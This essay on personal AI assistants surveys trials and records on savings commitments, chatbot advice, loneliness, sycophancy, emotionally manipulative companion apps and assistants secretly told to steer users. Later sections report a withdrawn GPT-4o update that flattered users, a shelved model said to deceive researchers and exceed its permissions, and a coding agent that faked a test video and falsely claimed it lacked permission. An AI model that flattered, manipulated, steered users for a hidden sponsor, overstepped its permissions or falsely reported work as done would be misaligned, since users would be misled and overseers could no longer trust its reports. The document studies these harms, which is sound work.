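Commitment can also backfire. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered low-income Filipinos an account with regular instalments and let them choose both the savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Innovations for Poverty Action, which carried out the research between 2011 and 2013, gives the sample as 913 households. The offer raised average bank savings substantially, but 55% of the people who opened an account defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour.

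Ruth's swim shows how a small penalty can be worse than none. On Thursday the swim is worth −1.6 to her, so an immediate fine of 2 would get her into the pool and she would never pay it. But if she thinks her β is 0.8, she expects the swim to be worth −0.4 and sets the fine at only 0.5. On Thursday she skips the swim and pays the fine as well. An assistant with years of records might estimate her β better than she can and suggest a fine that works, though she would also lose more if flu kept her from swimming. The research network J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of 21 commitment products and concluded that no single product suits everyone.

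Even a successful design can lose most of its effect over a working life. Many American employers enrol new staff in a pension plan automatically, and some also raise contributions each year unless the employee opts out. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) re-examined both policies in nine workplace plans. It accounted for three things that more optimistic estimates leave out: people change jobs, often before they have a full right to the employer's contributions; many withdraw the money when they leave; and many opt out of the yearly increases. Only 40% of employees with the increase as their default went through with the first one. Choi and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, automatic enrolment adds 0.6% of income to saving and automatic increases add 0.3%.

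The early figures were much higher. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports on firms that introduced both policies at once. The gap in saving between employees hired before and after the change was 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions, but 0.8% once the researchers used actual behaviour. For someone who earns $60,000, the long-run gains from the two policies are $540 a year. At the same salary, the increase in saving among volunteers in the first Save More Tomorrow plan would be $6,060 a year.

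A personal assistant might stop some of this leakage, because it stays with Ruth when she changes jobs and could transfer her pension for her. But it could also make the pension easier to cash in. A larger balance is also only a proxy for financial health. Someone who saves more into a pension while running up a credit card bill is not better off, and neither a bank's records nor an employer's would show this.

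### Taking a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular consumer models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

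In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed their chatbot's advice, although nobody had told it to give any. Politeness may have inflated both figures, because participants reported their own behaviour. Even among participants with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% when the advice itself was hard to reverse or had large consequences.

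The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood and mental health into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% range from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. The advice may not have caused the improvement, because people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

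Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell whether either conversation was better than none. The follow-up may also have come too early, since a person who takes good advice to retrain as a nurse could easily be more tired and poorer for two years.

Some of the chatbots received the participant's personal details and survey answers. Compared with impersonal advice, personalised advice raised the share of people who followed it from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved their well-being at follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues suspect the effect would be larger for a commercial product, which may remember hundreds of conversations.

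Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) partly tested that idea at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. Their 992 participants discussed a relationship topic with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot started afresh every day. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, much as a personal assistant does. For a third, it worked from a profile based on a long questionnaire.

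Participants felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice as the days went by. Memory made almost no difference to these changes, and repeated contact seems to have been enough to produce them. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a trial led by Kirk in which access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health, although it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

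People may have disclosed more when the chatbot had a memory. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster than it did without memory, but their own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ. This result was small and exploratory. If it holds up, an assistant with a memory will collect more about its users than they realise, and its provider will hold that information.

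After the five days, participants in the memory group felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not show this drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which recalls yesterday's conversation resembles a human confidant and so takes the place of one. But the group whose chatbot remembered nothing also became less comfortable, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and five days of dwelling on difficult relationships might make anyone warier of their friends.

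Talking to an AI about a long-term goal can also weaken a person's commitment to it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent ten days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or in an online journal. The researchers ran it first with students and then with a national online sample. Those who talked to the agent were less committed to their career plans afterwards than those who wrote in the journal.

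It is hard to say whether that was bad for them. Some doubt may be good for a student who chose law to please her parents, but not for one who was happily halfway through a nursing course. Both can get the same score on a questionnaire about commitment, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to ask each person some time later what they thought of the change.

### Loneliness, flattery and difficult goodbyes

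Friendship is one of Ruth's three goals, and she might neglect it because the assistant is easier company than Tom. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, looked for signs of this among 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

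These assignments had small effects. After controlling for time spent, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones did, but slightly less dependent. The benefits of voice faded among people who used it for longer each day.

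Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely on average and saw slightly less of other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the participants chose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have been the cause. For example, a man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might be lonelier by the fourth and talk to the chatbot more because of the breakup, and adjusting for his answers from the first week wouldn't account for that. The participants also weren't very heavy users. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the most frequent user averaged under 28.

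The evidence on flattery is stronger, because researchers can randomly choose who gets flattered. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

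Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed real conflicts from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat some participants' behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and other participants' behaviour as unreasonable and unacceptable. Participants answered questions on seven-point scales as soon as the conversation ended.

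| What participants reported | Effect of the agreeable model, compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher (1.04 points) |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 10% lower (0.49 points) |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher |

In the other two experiments, which used invented conflicts, agreeable replies reduced participants' willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after agreeable ones. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect.

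The live experiment may overstate the effect of an ordinary chatbot, because it compared a realistic agreeable model with an unrealistically critical one. The agreeable model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. The critical model's instructions, which Cheng and colleagues gave in a 2025 preprint, would make it condemn a user who had done nothing wrong. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical model making people too contrite. The researchers also tried neutral replies, but readers often took them for approval.

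In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may sometimes have been right. If Ruth had a controlling partner, an assistant that told her she owed him no apology would be helping her. The experiment also recorded intentions a few minutes after the conversation, and many people who feel entirely justified at first apologise within a few hours.

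Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, can keep people talking without pleasing them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as a plain goodbye. People stayed more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app.

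These were single conversations, so they do not show whether this helps or harms the apps in the long run. But they support Kleinberg and colleagues' warning against treating long sessions as a sign of satisfaction. A personal assistant needs long conversations less than a companion app does, but its provider would have much the same reason to make users feel guilty when they try to cancel.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

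An assistant may also serve someone other than its user. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again. The assistant was either neutral, secretly instructed to promote a harmful option, or given the same secret instruction and a list of psychological tactics.

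| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotions: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the neutral assistant's figure for money as 35.8%, which would narrow the gap but not close it. The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices. It may even have made the assistant's motive easier to notice, because 28.9% of participants with money problems mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% when it did not. A provider that wanted to steer its users would only need to instruct the assistant to do so, and would not need expertise in psychology.

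Oddly, in decisions about money, the neutral assistant moved people to the best option in 31.7% of cases, hardly more often than they moved to a harmful one. Either its advice was not very good or the options were hard to tell apart. The groups were also small, with roughly 40 people each, and nobody stood to lose anything by choosing badly.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran a much larger experiment with real payments and a better option for each investor. Investors first decided how much of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. Then they chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, someone who invested 45 units a period would keep (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units with A and (45 − 6) × 0.97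 = 37.8 with B. At 100 units a period, B is better, leaving 91.2 units compared with 89.2 for A. The better provider depends only on the amount invested, so market returns could not change which choice was right.

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had instructions to promote one of two providers, chosen at random. Its advice was presented either with a neutral label or as a service from the investor's bank. Other investors got advice from a person who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular provider. About 300 investors took part in each version.

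| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a neutral label | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Person with no financial training | 80% | 49% |

With no advice, 64% chose the better provider. So the same software could prevent most of the mistakes or nearly double them, depending on one line in its instructions. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model directly which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so misreading the fees does not explain the bad advice.

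Investors who used the bank's chatbot were warned that the bank had an interest in their decision, but the warning made no measurable difference. They were not told which choice would earn the bank its bonus, and a more specific notice, such as "we earn more if you choose B", might have worked better. Human financial professionals were more persuasive than untrained advisers but less persuasive than the chatbot.

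One weakness of the experiment is that participants lost little by choosing wrongly. Under its payment formula, with average growth, the wrong choice cost someone who invested 45 units a period about 4 pence in total, and someone who invested 100 about 6 pence. Few people would check the arithmetic for that amount. They might be more careful with a pension, though a difference of half a percentage point in annual fees is also easy to overlook, and over thirty years it reduces the final value of a lump sum by about 14%.

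### A few weeks out of thirty years

Ruth might keep her assistant from age 32 to 62. The table compares those 30 years with how long researchers followed people in the trials.

| Trial | Followed for | Share of thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Save More Tomorrow, first company | Just under four years | 13% at most |
| Ashraf and colleagues, locked savings account | One year | 3% |
| Fang and colleagues, daily chatbot use | Four weeks | 0.26% |
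| Luettgau and colleagues, personal advice | Two to three weeks | 0.19% at most |
| Soh and colleagues, career reflection | Ten days | 0.09% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, relationship advice | Five days | 0.05% |
| Cheng, Sabour, Greubel and their colleagues | One session | Almost none |

People spent even less time using the software. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the whole month.

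These results cannot simply be extrapolated to years of use, because some effects fade and others grow. The gains from automatic saving faded, and the effect of Luettgau and colleagues' conversations on well-being faded within three weeks. Other effects, including people's closeness to the chatbot and their readiness to take its advice, grew throughout the measurement period. The harm that Tomašev and colleagues modelled, in which an assistant holds its user to outdated values, would not appear in any of these trials, because few people's values change much in a month.

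Small trials can also miss rare harms. None of Luettgau and colleagues' 2,302 participants reported harmful or distressing content, but a filter removed risky replies before anyone saw them. Even without the filter, zero reports from 2,302 people would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.13%, or 13,000 of the ten million people who opened Muse accounts in its first weeks. Researchers also have to protect participants, so Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress. Those people may be the users an assistant is most likely to hurt.

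Across the trials, people's satisfaction was a poor guide to how well an assistant had served them, which a provider could easily miss. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most people praised an assistant that was working against them. Part of the reason is that people often rate advice before they know how it turns out, as Liang and colleagues' shoppers did.

Suppose Ruth asks whether it was unfair to cancel on Tom. An honest answer causes her 1 unit of discomfort now but leaves her 3 units better off later, because she makes up with him. A soothing answer gives her 1 unit of comfort now but leaves her 2 units worse off later. With β at 0.7, she would score each answer as follows.

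| How much of the later effect Ruth foresees | Honest answer | Soothing answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Half | +0.05 | +0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Present bias alone does not mislead her here, since she prefers the honest answer when she can see what will follow. She goes wrong when she can't, and the soothing answer, which earns the higher rating, makes that more likely. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which she would need to rate the answer properly.

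In the British trial, people who discussed a real problem felt worse afterwards than people who chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared within three weeks. If a company tuned its assistant to improve people's mood at the end of each conversation, the assistant would learn to change the subject whenever someone raised a problem.

Asking people later helps if they can see what went wrong. The savers in John's study knew that they had lost money. The investors in Greubel and colleagues' study would have ended up with a fund 2% or 3% smaller than it could have been, but an ordinary account statement would not show this. Similarly, if Tom stops ringing, Ruth may decide that he was never much of a friend, and her assistant may agree.

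Savings trials partly avoid this problem because a bank balance doesn't depend on what anyone has come to believe. The trials of advice, loneliness and conflict relied mostly on participants' self-reports. In a longer trial of personal assistants, researchers could collect bank records, medical records and counts of how often participants see their friends. With everyone's consent, they could also ask the friends.

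## Records of use: what deployed assistants have done

A provider's own records show what people ask for when they aren't in a trial with topics set by researchers. The most detailed published study of such records covers Claude's use as an ordinary chatbot, some months before the personal assistants went on sale.

### One week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone less in charge of their own life, which they define as coming to believe something false, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. By values they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, so values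 in this sense are close to reflective goals.

Suppose Ruth tells Claude that her friend Tom has been short with her. Claude might confirm that he is jealous of her new job, which it cannot know, and so distort her beliefs. It might call him a toxic friend, and she might accept that judgment without asking herself what she expects of a friend. Or it might write a message ending the friendship, which she sends unchanged.

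A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's information and treatment but may use that control well.

To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool in which language models read the conversations and people see only totals and summaries of similar cases. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where distortion was hardly an issue, such as coding help, which left 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors", circumstances that might make harm more likely. Anthropic's own summary of the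 study gives these approximate rates.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User is vulnerable | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| User is emotionally attached to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
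| User depends on the AI to function | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| User treats the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These figures are accurate enough to show roughly how common each pattern is. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5 with human raters on 50 conversations. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". In a separate check, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential.

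The averages also include software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations and almost never raised concern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). The paper's figure was about 5% for health and about 5% for society and culture. An assistant that looks after Ruth's friendships and health will spend more of its time on these subjects than Claude did.

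Ruth's assistant would also score badly on the scale for actions, even if it worked as advertised. A conversation counts as severe when the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life, and Ruth handed over decisions about her savings, friendships and health on the first day. Lowering an internet bill wouldn't count, since the scale concerns decisions that involve a person's values.

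Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so their rates per conversation are a poor guide to rates per person. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had one a day would have a 24% chance of at least one severe case of belief distortion in a year. But the risk is clearly uneven, because it rises with vulnerability, attachment and dependence. The same totals could come from a few people having severely distorting conversations every night.

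### Messages that people wished they had not sent

In the conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common problem was that Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought. It seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Users usually asked for this confirmation, built on it and asked again, so their beliefs grew more elaborate.

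The conversations with potential to distort users' actions mostly involved complete scripts, and mostly concerned personal relationships. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for the user over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, choosing the emojis and specifying how many hours to wait before sending. Users typically asked what to say, accepted the answer with little or no change and came back for the next message.

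Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, and involving actions in 0.018%, or about 270. In one group of about 50, people had sent a partner, an ex or a relative messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once. They felt the words were not theirs, or that they should have trusted their own intuition, and some had been rejected or blocked.

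Some of that regret may have been about the outcome, since people who get turned down often wish they had written something else, even when they wrote every word themselves. But complaints that a message didn't sound like its sender are hard to explain unless Claude's wording had replaced the sender's own.

These users still had to copy the text, open another app and press send, which gave them a moment to reread it. A personal assistant connected to Ruth's messages can remove those steps. If it asks her to approve each message, she again has a moment to reread it, though a tap takes less thought than copying and pasting.

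### What people rated highly

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but still above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them.

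Ratings of value judgements also fell below average once the distortion seemed to have happened. This result is weaker because Sharma and colleagues found no clear examples to check the classifier against.

The researchers used the same kind of data to look for a trend, since Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although it was spread over several months. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

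A change in which users rate their conversations could explain much of the rest of the increase. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 of the others are complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 7.1%, even though the number of worrying conversations is still 50. Sharma and colleagues list this among several explanations they can't separate.

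They also tested whether training would discourage such replies. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgement, had it write 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. That preference model was therefore less harmful than the raw thumbs-up figures would suggest, but it offered little protection.

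### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had already learned that giving users' ratings more weight in training can make a model sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week later, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

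OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score replies in different ways. For this update, it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight can suddenly make training favour flattery. In a made-up example, a careful reply scores 10 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If the total is the main score plus the user rating multiplied by 0.5, the careful reply wins by 12 to 11.5. If the multiplier rises to 0.7, the flattering reply wins by 13.3 to 12.8, even though the careful reply still scores higher on the main signal.

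The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

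Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking one, even when user tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI still considered user ratings a useful training signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its planned changes did not include giving them up.

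This real-world case supports what Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the ratings were only one of several changes. OpenAI also thought that user memory had sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI caught this update within days because the flattery was blatant. If the update had made the assistant agree with Ruth only slightly more often, mostly on evenings when she wanted to stay in, the same test users would have liked it and it might still be in use.

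### The first months of personal assistants

The companies had sold similar agents to enthusiasts before Muse and dots, with mixed results. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that early users of always-on agents found them fragile, unpredictable and in need of constant supervision for anything beyond low-risk experiments. The media and software company Every gave an agent to each of its employees. One helped a staff writer work faster, and another managed bug reports and feature requests. But the agents did not reliably follow directions, though they were much more reliable at explaining in detail why they hadn't done the work. Some answered a request with a yawning emoji, and at least one apparently failed to detect that it was connected to its tools.

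First impressions of dots were warmer. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, described using his dot increasingly often in the days after the launch. It began with almost no access to his accounts and asked for more as each task required, and he found these requests natural and well paced. His complaints were mainly practical. A dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and each user could have only one dot, so all its work ended up in a single long conversation that he could not search. The lack of search would matter more after a few years, when Ruth might want to look up what her assistant had told her about Tom the previous spring.

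The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) describes a live demonstration in which Dots also had problems. By December, Ortiz judged that the launch had generally been well received.

Siegler (2026) reported in *Profoundly Proactive* that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store on 27 October, and took this as a sign that it was more than a fad. Siegler also thought that most people "still have absolutely no idea what to do with" such assistants. Downloads don't measure whether the people who installed Muse are any closer to their goals.

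The reviewers are also unusual users. Voorhees has two spare computers running scripts. Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, already had an agent handling bug reports before he tried dots. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) presents dots as part of OpenAI's plan to make ChatGPT an operating system for work. People like this will notice quickly if an agent fails to update a script, but only a much later review could show whether it has kept anyone swimming through the winter.

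### When the assistant says it has finished

On 28 September 2026, the day before it introduced dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But in internal tests, it had ignored instructions, gone beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

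Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that GPT-6 Astra's successor did worse than it on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. GPT-6 Astra reported its work accurately more often than its successor, but may not always do so.

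OpenAI cancelled the release, so the public never used this model. The episode is therefore evidence about testing more than about use. It is also evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product for this kind of fault. The fault matters a great deal in a personal assistant, because people hand over chores so they can stop thinking about them.

Suppose Ruth's assistant attempts 100 chores a month that would each take her ten minutes, and fails at five. Checking whether a chore is done takes her three minutes.

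| What the assistant reports | What Ruth does | Her time | Chores left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five failures | Does those five herself | 50 minutes | 0 |
| Four failures, and one false "done" | Trusts it and does four | 40 minutes | 1 |
| Four failures, and one false "done" | Checks all 96 reported successes and does five | 338 minutes | 0 |
| Five false reports of "done" | Checks all 100 and does five | 350 minutes | 0 |

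One false report makes her month's work almost seven times as long if she wants to be sure that everything is done. Reducing the false reports from five to one saves her only 12 minutes, because she still doesn't know which report is false. In practice she would check payments and leave restaurant bookings unchecked. That is sensible, but she could miss failures that are hard to see. The electricity company will write to her about an unpaid bill, but if the assistant records an apology to Tom that was never sent, he may just stop calling.

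Asking the assistant for proof may not help. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal testing environment. The agent falsely claimed that it lacked permission and supplied a convincing video from a different environment. Luu then repeated the check by hand and discovered that the agent had built an artificial environment to fake the result.

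Luu went on to use such agents more heavily, because thorough automatic testing can catch their mistakes in software. Some of Ruth's chores can also be checked independently. Her bank can confirm that $700 reached her savings, whatever the assistant says, but there is no such test for whether the assistant declined Tom's invitation kindly.

False reports also make the records unreliable. A researcher or grading model that reads "I've sent it" in a transcript will count the task as a success unless the outbox is also available to check.

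### What never reaches the record

Nobody knows what the people who regretted their messages would have written by themselves. Suppose 1,000 people send a difficult message drafted by an assistant and 50 regret it. If 80 of the 1,000 would have regretted their own version, the assistant reduced the number of regrets by 30, but if only 20 would have, it increased the number by 30. The transcripts would look the same either way. Researchers would have to assign the help at random to tell the two cases apart, and the trials that did so lasted weeks at most.

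Records also tend to end before the consequences of an assistant's advice are known. Sharma and colleagues could count regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone who ended a relationship on Claude's advice and regretted it two years later would have no reason to tell Claude. A provider whose assistant keeps notes for a decade could in principle follow such a person, but the notes would be written by the same software whose influence was being studied, and studying them would mean examining private lives much more closely than Clio does.

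Harms are hardest to find when they leave the user content. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement went on believing them. Some of the harm from a personal assistant may come from what it doesn't do. If it stops suggesting dinner with Tom because Ruth has declined three times, there is no message for her to rate or complain about, or for a classifier to check.

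## Market and audit evidence: the power of whoever controls the assistant

If Ruth's assistant stops suggesting dinner with Tom, she can't tell whether the model has misjudged her or whoever controls it earns more when she spends the evening shopping. The provider's records might show which, but the provider decides who sees them. Outsiders have to rely on what companies tell investors about their income and on experiments that test how readily models favour a sponsor over the user.

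### Where a controller can act

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to find a cheaper internet contract. If the developer trained the model by rewarding replies that led to a sale, the assistant will lean towards selling. This influence is the hardest kind to find, because it lies in billions of numbers inside the model rather than in text an auditor could read.

When Ruth writes to her assistant, the model first receives the provider's standing instructions, which users normally don't see. One line in them can turn good advice into bad, as the trials with hidden aims showed. A provider can change that line within minutes, for all users or only for those in one city.

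The assistant then searches only the services it is connected to. If the provider has a deal with one comparison site, an internet company missing from that site has no chance. Payment routes also matter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* that an analysis of Muse's code found three checkout methods, one of which sends orders to Shopify stores through a shared protocol. A shop that supports the smoothest method has an advantage, even if nobody at Meta intended it.

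The assistant finds twelve contracts and shows Ruth three, in an order it chooses. It selects them using its memory of her. "Wants the lowest price" and "hates unreliable companies" might both be fair summaries of what she has said, but they lead to different contracts. Timing matters too. If the assistant raises the subject three weeks before her contract renews, she can leave, but if it waits until the day after, she may have to stay another year.

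Small pushes at each of these points add up. Suppose Ruth has a 25% chance of choosing a sponsor's contract. One push that multiplies the odds by 1.1 raises this to 27%. Six such pushes, one each through training, instructions, partners, ranking, memory and timing, raise it to 37%.

A government can also use the provider's position. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. An investigator interested in Ruth could seek ten years of notes on whom she meets, what she earns and what worries her. In a country with weak courts, the government could also make the provider change the assistant's advice. Mark Zuckerberg offers a partial answer in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot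 see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. But he also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which is difficult if the companies cannot read what those people write.

### Twelve billion dollars, ten dollars at a time

If 100 million people each spend $500 a month through an assistant, they spend $600 billion a year. A controller who diverts 2% of this to favoured sellers moves $12 billion a year, but each user's share is only $10 a month. If Ruth makes ten purchases of $50 a month, this diversion changes one purchase every five months.

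Most of the $12 billion may be a transfer between sellers rather than a loss to users. If the favoured kettle is as good as the other one and costs the same, Ruth loses nothing, but the shop that would have sold her the other kettle loses a sale. That makes the power of whoever controls the assistant easier to overlook, because it hurts sellers more than users.

Ruth can't check her assistant's recommendation by comparing it with the one a friend received, because the two of them have different budgets and tastes, and even honest advice would differ. She also never sees the nine contracts her assistant rejected.

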